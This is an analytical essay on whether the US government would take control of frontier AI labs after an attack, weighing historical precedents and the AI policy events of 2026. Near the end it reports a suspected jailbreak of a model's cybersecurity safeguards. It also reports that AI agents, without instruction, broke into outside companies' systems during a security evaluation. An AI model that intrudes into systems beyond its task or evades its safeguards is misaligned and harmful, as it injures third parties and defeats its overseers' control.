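If a government merged the AI labs, the single project could still keep rival teams working on rival methods, as Groves did. But it could also reject a good idea. The Manhattan Project did so, and in 1944 it was lucky that someone outside its control had kept working on the idea.

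Secrecy began before the Army joined the project. In 1940 Bush stopped the publication of papers on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists from his committee, although by late 1941 he had put Enrico Fermi, an Italian, in charge of theoretical studies. Groves later compartmentalized the work, so people knew little beyond their own task. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling thinks the secrecy proved useful because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. It also kept voters from objecting to the program, since they did not know it existed.

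By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, and its plants and workforce were comparable in size to the American car industry. The United States bombed Hiroshima one week short of three years after it created the Manhattan Engineer District. The district ran the country's nuclear program until the end of 1946.

### The monopoly of 1946

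The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed about 210,000 people by early 1946, so Congress knew what the technology could do when it debated who should control it. Groves, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. This is the closest nuclear precedent for state control as a response to mass killing, but it matches the AI scenario poorly because the United States had carried out the bombings itself and was not reacting to an attack on its own people.

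The main fight was over whether the military or civilians should have control. Many of the project's scientists opposed the first bill, which kept a strong military presence and under which people who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative put civilians in charge, and President Harry Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass a law, even though government dominance was broadly accepted and there were no nuclear companies to defend their profits.

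The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of every plant in the country that produced fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also took ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced later, and had to pay just compensation to anyone who lost property this way. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections. Uranium ore could remain in private hands, but once it was mined, transferring it usually required a license.

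The Act also controlled information, through a category called *Restricted Data*. The 1954 version of the law defines this as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the special material they need, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data, so a physicist working alone could in principle produce Restricted Data. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

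The Act mostly prevented a private nuclear industry from starting. On paper it was hard nationalization of a whole technology, but the government took very little from private owners because the Army had already paid for the plants and held the monopoly during the war.

Congress began to allow a private nuclear industry in 1954, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* was meant to encourage widespread participation in peaceful uses of atomic energy. It provided for commercial licenses, but the government still owned the nuclear material. In 1964, Congress struck out its finding that national security required government ownership, according to notes to the US Code reposted by CustomsMobile. The notes also state that private ownership left the government's regulatory powers intact.

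Nuclear policy moved from state ownership toward licensing. The Cairo Review's stages of control over AI move in the opposite direction, toward state ownership. The later nuclear history suggests that the government may not need to own a dangerous technology once the controls on it work.

### Where AI differs

| | Atomic energy around 1940 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | University physicists, several of them refugees from Europe | Researchers employed by private labs |
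| Commercial market | None | Paying customers across the economy |
| Money | Foundation grants and small sums from the government | Very large private investment, and shareholders who expect a return |
| Civilian use | A hope for the future | Everyday work, such as programming and customer support |
| Key asset | Material that only huge plants could make in quantity | Trained parameters, which anyone who obtains the file can copy |

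Private ownership would make a takeover much more expensive now. The Manhattan Project cost about $24 billion in 2023 dollars, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The market valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when it listed its shares, so buying that one lab at its market price would cost more than 80 times as much as the entire Manhattan Project. A government could spend less by taking control without taking ownership, but the shareholders would still have a great deal to lose and good lawyers to defend their interests.

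A government takeover of a frontier AI lab would be more disruptive than the Manhattan Project was, because the lab already has customers. No hospital or bank depended on plutonium in 1942. Civilian uses developed within the government's program, and the first radioactive isotope for medical use came from its reactor at Oak Ridge in August 1946. If the government took over a frontier lab today, it would immediately have to decide whether to keep serving the lab's customers. Cutting them off to concentrate on defense would hurt businesses at once, while continuing to serve them would require officials to run a large software company.

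The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how easily someone can copy the essential component. Making fissionable material took factories so large that by the end of the war Oak Ridge was using one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Someone who learned how the factories worked still could not build one at home. Congress could therefore control bombs by controlling a few enormous sites and a small quantity of metal.

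The closest equivalent in AI to a nuclear plant is the computing cluster on which a lab trains its models. Clusters are large, expensive and hard to hide, so a government could own or license them, much as the 1946 Act dealt with nuclear plants. This would give it some control over who trains the next frontier model, but it would do little about copies of a model that are already in other hands. Unlike a bomb, a model can be duplicated by anyone who has a copy.

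A secrecy rule like Restricted Data would help stop leaks of parameters and training methods that labs have kept secret, but it would come too late for everything AI researchers have already published.

### Arguments over the analogy

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made one of the fuller cases for a Manhattan Project for AI in May 2023. It wanted the government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a joint venture under a civilian agency. Low-risk work would stay with the companies. They would have to disclose plans for medium-risk work and accept outside audits. The most dangerous training runs could happen only in secure, government-owned data centers cut off from outside networks, where the companies could still do their own research under official supervision.

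The reasons are mainly about safety. Companies have little commercial incentive to train a model that might be dangerous just to see how it misbehaves, or to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inefficient model that is easier to understand. A government could pay for both. The Foundation concedes that the analogy is imperfect, but it likes that the Manhattan Project set out to master a dangerous technology rather than slow it down. Its plan would be a partial takeover, which it justifies by how soon very capable AI might arrive rather than by an attack.

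People use "Manhattan Project" to describe different degrees of state control. The congressional commission that borrowed the name in 2024 was asking for contracts and priority orders. Others invoke nuclear weapons when they mostly want a regulator with the power to refuse. PJ Media's *Who Should Control AI's Most Disruptive Tools?*, a conservative commentary from April 2026 that draws on reporting by The Free Press, describes the views of Charles Jennings, an AI entrepreneur. Jennings thinks the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model should lead to institutions like those the United States built around nuclear weapons. He proposes something well short of state ownership, a national laboratory that would examine every frontier model and could block its release. He compares this to the government's review of new drugs.

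PJ Media objects that nuclear regulators became so cautious and slow that the result was a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses private reactors, so the regulators' record is better evidence against strict licensing than against a state-run project. The Manhattan Project was state-run and moved extremely fast. The commentary also mentions Dean Ball, later a White House adviser on AI, who in 2024 criticized the idea of giving the government command-and-control powers over AI development. Such opponents largely share Thierer's worries about innovation.

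Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* rejects the analogy for nearly the opposite reason. The opinion piece responds to a social media post in which the Department of Energy called for a new Manhattan Project to win the AI race, and warns that such a project might succeed in the way the first one did. It argues that secrecy created fear and damaged democratic institutions, that the race with Germany continued after the German threat had largely gone, and that the project led to an arms race that could have ended civilization. It calls instead for a global effort to demilitarize AI.

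The piece is right that the German threat had faded, but it gives too little weight to the fact that the people running the project did not know this. Its more useful example is Leo Szilard, who helped Einstein write the letter that started the American program and in 1945 drafted a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan. The petition failed. AI researchers who want a government takeover for safety's sake should expect to have about as much say afterwards as Szilard did.

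None of these writers shows whether a crash program would speed up AI. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that this depends on whether the science is mature enough for researchers to divide the remaining problem into well-defined pieces and work on many of them at once. Nuclear physics met this condition by 1942 but not in 1932, and they think that even spending 40% of US GDP would probably not have produced a working bomb by 1935. A government can also misjudge when the science is ready. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on an ambitious AI program when nobody understood what general intelligence would require.

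On their account, governments will suddenly become much keener on a crash program once they believe that money can buy the remaining progress. The MAUD report had roughly this effect in 1941. Bush already knew that uranium was dangerous, but from the report he learned how someone might build a bomb and how long it would take. A terrorist attack with AI would be strong evidence of danger, but it would not by itself give officials a plan for building better AI.

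The largest American technology companies can now together afford an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas estimated that matching the project at its peak, when it took about 0.4% of GDP, would cost around $80 billion a year, and they assumed that only a few rich states could afford it. By 2026 the companies were together investing several times as much each year, largely in AI. The government's money turned a research program into an industry in 1942, but the AI industry already exists, so a government project would have to offer something the companies cannot buy, such as much tighter security or the authority to make competitors share their work.

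## What did the US government take over after 9/11 and the anthrax letters?

The autumn of 2001 is better evidence than the Manhattan Project of what a government does when an attack involves existing private companies, because the Army had no atomic industry to seize in 1942. On September 11, hijackers used four airliners belonging to two American companies to kill almost 3,000 people. Within weeks, somebody was mailing anthrax to journalists and senators. A frightened Congress quickly passed major laws. Yet the government took over only one job that private firms had been doing, and it left the airlines, phone companies and private biology laboratories with their owners.

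### Airport screening

In 2001 the airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually hired security firms to do it. The Congressional Research Service's *A Return to Private Security Screening at Airports?* reports that there were 66 such firms in 1999. Their screeners earned an average of $5.75 an hour in 2000, 60 cents above the federal minimum wage, and annual staff turnover exceeded 100% in many places. There were no uniform standards for selecting or training screeners.

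The government had responded to earlier attacks with rules. Hijackers took 134 domestic flights between 1961 and 1972, and from 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made airlines screen their passengers. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, Congress put federal security managers in the largest airports, but the airlines kept control of screening. In a 1996 law, Congress told the FAA to study whether the government or the airports should do the screening instead. Airport operators argued that more handovers between organizations would mean more chances to lose track of a suspect, and the FAA left the airlines in charge. The law also required the FAA to certify the screening firms, but the agency was still writing the certification rules on September 11, 2001.

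The government relied on lighter measures for years and federalized airport screening only after a much larger attack. This fits the idea that a second AI attack would be more likely than the first to cause a takeover. Congress also already had a proposal to draw on, because officials had considered and rejected federal screening in the 1990s.

Even after September 11, the House wanted only the supervisors of airport screeners to be federal employees, while the Senate wanted the screeners to be federal employees too. The Senate largely won, and President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19, ten weeks after the attacks. The act (U.S. Congress, *107th Congress Public Law 71*) gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) one year to put federal screeners in the airports. In the meantime, the TSA could take over the airlines' screening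 contracts if it paid adequate compensation.

The TSA met the deadline. It hired more than 44,000 screeners from 1.4 million candidates and staffed 429 airports, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). The transportation secretary called the effort the largest peacetime mobilization in the country's history.

The government nationalized a function, airport security screening. The airlines had little reason to fight for it because it cost them money. Many of the screening firms had only month-to-month contracts, so they had little property to defend. A frontier lab would fight much harder to keep its models.

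A government could take a single function from the labs. Federal employees might decide who gets access to a model's most dangerous capabilities, or watch for customers who ask suspicious questions about pathogens, while the labs went on building and selling models. This would go further than a new rule but fall well short of hard nationalization. It would also be harder than staffing airport checkpoints, which are physically separate from the aircraft. Many of a model's safeguards come from how the lab trained it, so officials could not run them without getting involved in the lab's research.

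The 2001 law left some room for private firms. It set up a trial at up to five airports and later allowed others to apply for private screeners, who had to work under federal supervision and be paid at least as much as federal screeners. Twenty airports use them today, including San Francisco and Kansas City. In 2026 the TSA tried to expand private screening through a program called Gold+, which would also have let contractors buy and maintain the checkpoint equipment. AFAR's *TSA’s Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled* reports that the agency dropped the program on August 24 without giving a specific reason. The union that represents TSA officers had opposed it. Federal employees still do the screening at nearly every large airport.

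Dependence on Congress for funding has been an unexpected weakness of federal airport screening. In April 2026 the TSA's acting head told a House subcommittee that funding lapses had shut the agency down for 109 days of that fiscal year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes*. Federal screeners had until recently missed almost $1 billion in pay, and more were calling in sick or quitting, while private screeners had not missed a paycheck. A state-run AI project could have the same problem, and its researchers would find other jobs more easily than airport screeners do.

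### The airlines

The government helped the airlines much sooner than it put federal screeners in airports. On September 22, Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in emergency assistance. According to the congressional auditors at GAO, the money covered losses from the government's order grounding all flights, along with further losses from the attacks through the end of the year. The law also offered loan guarantees, made it easier for airlines to get insurance, and had the government assume some of their liability, according to the White House budget office's summary, OMB (2002). American Action Forum's *Evaluating Assistance to the Airlines* puts the grants and loan-guarantee disbursements at nearly $7 billion.

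The government regulated the airline industry more heavily but did not nationalize it. The November 2001 law ordered stronger cockpit doors and made airlines give air marshals free seats. The airlines whose planes were hijacked kept their owners, and taxpayers covered part of their losses.

An AI attack could plausibly lead the government to compensate the labs instead of taking them over, though people who expect a takeover rarely discuss this outcome. Suppose terrorists used a lab's closed model and the government ordered every lab to switch off its best models for a month. The order would lose the labs a lot of money, much as a government order did to the airlines in 2001, and hospitals and banks that relied on the models would want them back. The labs could ask for compensation and protection from lawsuits, but they would be less likely to get it if their own carelessness had helped the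 attackers. Most Americans saw the airlines as victims after September 11, and they might not see an AI company that way.

### A merger and a secret program

The largest change in the government's own structure came more than a year later, on November 25, 2002, when Bush signed a law creating the Department of Homeland Security. He had earlier set up a White House office under Tom Ridge to coordinate domestic security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, critics in Congress complained that agencies were resisting Ridge's oversight and that he had no control over their budgets. Most of the new department's 22 agencies and 180,000 employees came together on March 1, 2003, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fact Sheet* (2004).

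After September 11, weak coordination among government agencies led to a merger, which people who expect a single AI project could cite as a precedent. But the agencies already belonged to the government, so nobody had to buy out shareholders. Even so, Congress left two of the most powerful security agencies, the FBI and the CIA, out of the new department, so merging rival companies would surely be harder.

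The government gained new surveillance authority. Congress widened investigators' powers in the Patriot Act of October 2001. By then Bush had gone further in secret. On October 4 he issued the first classified authorization for what became known as the President's Surveillance Program, according to an official statement reposted by The Black Vault. The program let the National Security Agency intercept some international communications without a warrant. The inspectors general of five agencies explain in their *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009) that the president renewed it about every 45 days and changed its details over time. They found that it had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a New York Times summary quoted by Nancy Pelosi's office in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance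 Program* (2009).

The phone companies stayed private. In 2008 Congress authorized the program's remaining activities and protected companies from lawsuits over their help. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but the government kept the power to intercept foreigners' messages inside the United States without individual warrants.

Of the four responses to September 11, this one would be the easiest to repeat with AI. A president could secretly arrange for officials to read users' conversations with a model, or to use a version of the model that the public cannot get. Outsiders might not find out for years, and share registers would show no sign of a takeover because the lab's ownership would stay the same. This kind of hidden emergency power is a danger in its own right.

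### The anthrax letters

The anthrax attacks were far smaller than September 11, but they are closer to the case that worries people most because the weapon was biological. Somebody mailed at least four, and possibly five, letters containing anthrax spores. Doctors identified 22 cases, five of them fatal, between October 4 and November 20, 2001, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

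Congress responded by regulating the people who worked with dangerous pathogens. A 1996 law had dealt mainly with shipments of them between laboratories. The new law, which Bush signed on June 12, 2002, required people to register if they possessed, used or transferred *select agents*, the government's term for the germs and toxins it considers most dangerous. Anyone holding a select agent that threatened human health had to notify the health department by September 10, according to the University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program*. *Responding to Bioterrorism*, a law review article, says the letters sent to congressional offices made lawmakers keenly aware of how unprepared the country was.

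The government next paid private companies for defenses. Drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax treatment they might never sell. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, let the health secretary promise to buy a medicine several years before it was ready. It also allowed the emergency use of medicines that the Food and Drug Administration had not yet approved. Congress had already set aside up to $5.593 billion for the project over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Congress later authorized another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018. Some BioShield money went to other purposes.

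The federal government therefore gained authority over dangerous germs and became a guaranteed customer for the companies that made treatments. It did not take over private laboratories or drug companies. Like biology, AI has many legitimate users and can help defend against the attacks it makes possible, so a government that had just suffered an AI-assisted biological attack would have good reason to repeat what Congress did in 2002 and 2004. The main argument for expecting it to go further is that the letters killed only five people, while the attack in the AI scenario kills thousands. The letters did arrive just after September 11, when the public was ready to accept drastic measures, but nobody knows what Congress would have done if they had killed 5,000 people.

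Congress also passed the pathogen law long before anyone knew where the anthrax had come from. The Justice Department closed the case nearly eight years later, on February 19, 2010. This suggests a dispute over AI's role in an attack might not delay new rules. Rules for everyone who holds anthrax make sense whoever sent the letters, but taking over a particular company is much harder to justify before investigators have traced the attack to its product.

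### The suspect worked for the government

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had carried out the attacks alone. He was a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, where he worked on defenses against anthrax. He died in an apparent suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why investigators had cleared an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill.

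The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its science. In February 2011 the review committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, but found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the material came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee's chair said the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. The committee did not examine the rest of the case, such as evidence from ordinary detective work, and did not say that the FBI had the wrong man. The Justice Department replied that it had based its conclusion on the whole investigation, not the science alone.

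If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from inside a government laboratory that existed to protect people from such attacks. State custody of a dangerous technology does not remove *insider risk*, the danger that someone with authorized access will misuse or steal it. An employee of a nationalized AI lab, like an employee of a private one, could copy a model's parameters or use a version without safeguards. The government might well be better at vetting staff and guarding buildings, but it had vetted Ivins too. Doubts about the case weaken this example, but they don't make state custody look much safer, because if Ivins was not the attacker, the largest investigation of a biological attack in US history failed to identify who was.

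### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The US government has taken over a large private industry before. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and by that winter freight was piling up because the railroads could not load and ship it. On December 26, President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take control of the railroads, and two days later it did. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* puts the system at some 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers.

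Wilson explained his reasons in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, the statement that accompanied the proclamation. Private managers had tried to run the competing lines as one system, but he wrote that "no zeal or ability could overcome insuperable obstacles". One obstacle was antitrust law, which restricted how far competing railroads could pool their business. The government suspended those restrictions, ran the railroads as a single system, and ordered standard locomotives and cars that any line could use.

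Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* describes the government's takeover of the railroads as a rental in which the companies kept title to their property. Under a law of March 1918, the owners received the average income they had earned in the years before the takeover. Congress also promised to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty.

Wilson's takeover of the railroads was hard nationalization through direct command. It is a closer precedent for a single AI project than anything that happened in 2001, because the government made competing companies work as one without owning any of them. But its reasons were unlike those in the AI attack scenario. The country was fighting a world war and needed the railroads to carry more soldiers and supplies than competing companies could manage, whereas nobody had used a train as a weapon. In 2001, the obvious failure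 was in a security check that the government could take over separately, and the airlines did not need to become one company to fly safely. Wilson also had clear authority, because a 1916 law let the president take over transportation systems in wartime.

A government would have a similar reason to merge the AI labs if it needed AI for a war and competition between the labs kept it from getting enough. A terrorist attack would not by itself create that need, but an attack by a foreign state might if it started a war.

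After the armistice, William McAdoo, who was both treasury secretary and head of the railroad administration, asked Congress for five more years of government control. He thought the railroads needed large investments that private owners were unlikely to make, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. Congress refused, and the companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, with a six-month profit guarantee and more than $530 million in federal money. The head of an AI project would probably make the same argument as McAdoo, and could add that a foreign rival was catching up.

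AI labs would also be harder to give back than the railroads, which each still had their own tracks when government control ended. If researchers from three labs spent two years building one model together, Congress could return the labs' offices and computers, but the researchers would know one another's secrets and it would be unclear which company owned the model.

### Do crisis powers last?

The best-known account of what happens to emergency powers after an emergency is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argued that a series of national crises wore down the traditional limits on the US government. After each crisis the government shrank, but not to its former size, which Higgs called the *ratchet effect*. According to a summary by the book's publisher, the Independent Institute, the government was by the usual measures three to six times as large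 in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs thinks spending measures miss part of the effect, because a government's powers can grow even when its budget does not.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), doubts that crises explain most of the growth of government. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government became one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914. The ratchet also became much stronger in the twentieth century, so something besides crises must have changed.

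Cowen's criticism is good if the question is why governments are large. For AI, the narrower question is whether powers the government takes after an attack will outlast the emergency, and the responses of 2001 mostly support Higgs on this. The TSA still screens passengers, the Department of Homeland Security still exists, researchers still register their pathogens, and part of the secret surveillance program became permanent law.

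The railroads are the main exception, although they went back to private management under federal supervision. Their owners wanted them back, and the law already specified when federal control would end. The screening firms had few assets to recover, and the new federal screeners had a union that wanted to protect their jobs. Like the railroads, a nationalized AI lab would have wealthy owners who wanted it back. So anyone who wants a takeover to be temporary should insist on an end date in the original law, before the project has employees and contractors who depend on it.

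### How far these cases can be trusted

People remember the crises after which a government did something dramatic, so a list of famous precedents will make takeovers look more common than they are. The railroads, for example, appear here because the government seized them. Estimating how often attacks lead to takeovers would require a list of every comparable attack, including those that changed little. Without that list, these cases can show what a government might do, but not how likely it is to do it.

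September 11 and the anthrax letters also happened within weeks of each other, under the same president and Congress, so they are hardly two independent tests. None of these cases involved a private company's general-purpose technology giving attackers the knowledge to kill thousands of people. The table includes the Lockerbie bombing as a partial correction, because private screening continued after that mass killing.

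| Shock | What the state took | What stayed private | What it later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad breakdown during war, 1917 | Command of a whole industry | Ownership of the railroads | Almost everything, in 1920 |
| Fear of a German atomic bomb, from 1939 | A new technology, with a legal monopoly from 1946 | The contractors that ran the plants | Much of the monopoly, from 1954 |
| Lockerbie bombing, 1988 | More oversight of airport security | Airlines and passenger screening | Nothing; the 2001 law went further |
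| September 11: airport security | The function of screening | Airlines | A little; 20 airports now use private screeners |
| September 11: airline losses | Nothing; it paid the airlines | Airlines | Nothing to reverse |
| September 11: poor coordination | Nothing private; it merged 22 of its own agencies | Not applicable | The department still exists |
| September 11: fear of further plots | Authority to intercept communications | Phone companies | Bulk collection of phone records, in 2015 |
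| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Authority over who may hold dangerous pathogens | Private laboratories and drug companies | The controls remain |

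## How has Washington responded to the AI scares of 2026?

The events of 2026 gave the US government several reasons to take control of the labs, all of them much smaller than a mass-casualty attack. One model proved unusually good at finding security holes in software, someone reportedly found a way around another model's safeguards, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Each time, officials had to decide how much control they wanted, and by early December they had not taken over a lab. The year is only a partial test of the claim, because it indicates which measures officials try first but not what they would do if an attack killed thousands of people.

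### A dispute over military use

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had already put Claude into classified systems, but it would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to rule out lawful uses, and it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which keeps a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic went to court.

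The Pentagon's formal power here was limited to that of a customer. It could stop buying from Anthropic and make its contractors stop too, but it gained no say over what Anthropic built or who else could use it.

The Cairo Review argues that disputes like this make nationalization plausible, because a military that depends on a model will not accept the developer's veto. The argument has some merit, since reports by early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But if those reports are right, the government also got what it wanted from Anthropic without nationalizing it, within months of a bitter public fight with the company.

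Alex Karp and Sam Altman made their remarks about nationalization during this dispute, around the start of March. Futurism reported that Elon Musk replied "Good point" to Karp's warning about companies that say "screw the military". The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. All four were talking about a dispute between the military and its suppliers, not about terrorism.

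### Early access to new models

Anthropic restricted Mythos before the government acted. It gave the model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and offered to help the government defend against the risks. The White House later asked Anthropic not to add customers, an improvised form of control with no specific law behind it.

The Cairo Review argues that when a lab holds back a model because of what it can do, it accepts the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But someone who wants a takeover also needs to show that the company can't be trusted to hold such a model back, and Anthropic had just held one back without being ordered to.

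President Trump's June 2 executive order made early government access to AI models official policy, though voluntary. During the 30-day access period, officials test the model against classified benchmarks under confidentiality rules. The order rejects any system of licenses or advance permission. The Cairo Review calls this "state access without formal state control".

It is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and constant consultation before major launches. A lab that refused would annoy the government, which is an important customer, controls the lab's exports, and can speed up or slow down its data centers. Still, this expectation is weaker than a legal duty, because a lab can ignore it if the stakes are high enough and its lawyers are confident.

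The administration had not decided how public its voluntary testing arrangement should be. The Commerce Department posted a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the testing, then soon took it down.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government sent Anthropic a binding export directive that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern.

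Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5. Its safeguards limited its help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The warning reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, a cloud company. Anthropic said that the problem was narrow and did not justify such broad restrictions, and that it had received no detailed written evidence. Much of the story remains classified or disputed, and the public evidence concerns a way to misuse the model rather than a completed attack.

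This event comes closer than any other in 2026 to the first two links of the chain, in which misuse leads to state control. The government intervened within days of the model's release, although the misuse was only suspected and nobody had died.

The government used export controls. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind. The legal theory is doubtful, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Commerce might have argued that each answer Fable 5 gave to a foreigner was an export, but the letter required a license for the models themselves and did not mention answers. Commerce's export bureau has said that merely potential access to controlled technology is not a release of it.

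Anthropic complied the same day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too, an example of how easily officials who improvise can end up with more control than they asked for.

The government then eased the restrictions in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. This was soft nationalization, because for a few days officials chose a private company's customers while the company's owners stayed the same.

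On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a license. This was 18 days after the first letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said the two sides had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

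The government apparently wanted better safeguards and a cooperative company, and it withdrew the order once it had promises of both. It did not ask for shares, board seats or a permanent veto over releases. Someone who expects takeovers could argue that the threat of another order is a kind of veto, and that is partly right. Anthropic now knows that officials can take its best model off the market on a Friday evening without explaining why, and it will surely consult them more carefully before the next launch.

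The Cairo Review argues that Fable 5 showed nobody had settled who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Labs, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House had improvised a procedure. The Review predicts that future incidents will lead to clearer legal authority, mandatory reporting and a formal review process. It also notes the cloud companies' unusual position. If a handful of them host all the leading models, a government could control releases through them without owning a lab.

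### Talk of public shares

On June 5, a week before the Fable 5 letter, Trump discussed ownership of the AI companies, telling reporters that the public could become their partners. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It would be a beautiful thing." One version of the idea was a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. According to Tech Times, Anthropic did not take part.

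Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a 50% tax, payable in stock, that would make the government the largest shareholder in most companies that paid it. It is the only prominent proposal of 2026 that would by itself come close to hard nationalization, though the government's control would depend on whether its shares carried votes. Both Trump and Sanders aimed to share the profits from AI rather than respond to an attack.

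Trump has a record of acting on such ideas. His administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier governments mostly took stakes in companies during wars or crises and with Congress's approval, but his administration acted without that approval. The largest stake is 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign over his past ties to China, and within days the two men agreed on the stake.

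The government may next take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on. Trump said on November 23 that he would have "loved" to own part of it but worried about accusations of insider trading. By December 1, White House officials were saying people should take the idea seriously, although Trump had not raised it with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

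In August, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, suggested a different route to public ownership. If the market decides that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make money, they argue, the United States should consider nationalizing them and developing AI as a public good. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarizes the proposal, which first appeared in The Guardian. Anthropic's success on the stock market since then makes its failure look unlikely. But the argument also matters if an attack is traced to a lab's model, because lawsuits and lost customers could destroy much of the lab's value within hours. A takeover that would cost $2 trillion in November might then be cheap, and the lab's owners might even ask for it.

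### From the Hugging Face breach to the Super Intelligence Force

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. This was misalignment rather than misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. It was also more serious than the Fable 5 jailbreak in that it had a real victim.

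The government's response was nevertheless milder. A group of House Democrats demanded explanations from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside systems, and called for hearings. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. These inquiries can embarrass a company and force it to hand over documents, but they do not give anyone control of its models.

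One explanation is that the June 12 directive suited the earlier case better. Export controls keep foreigners away from a technology, which makes some sense if the worry is that they will misuse it, but the controls do nothing about agents that misbehave inside the lab's own tests. Or perhaps officials had decided after June that such orders caused too much trouble.

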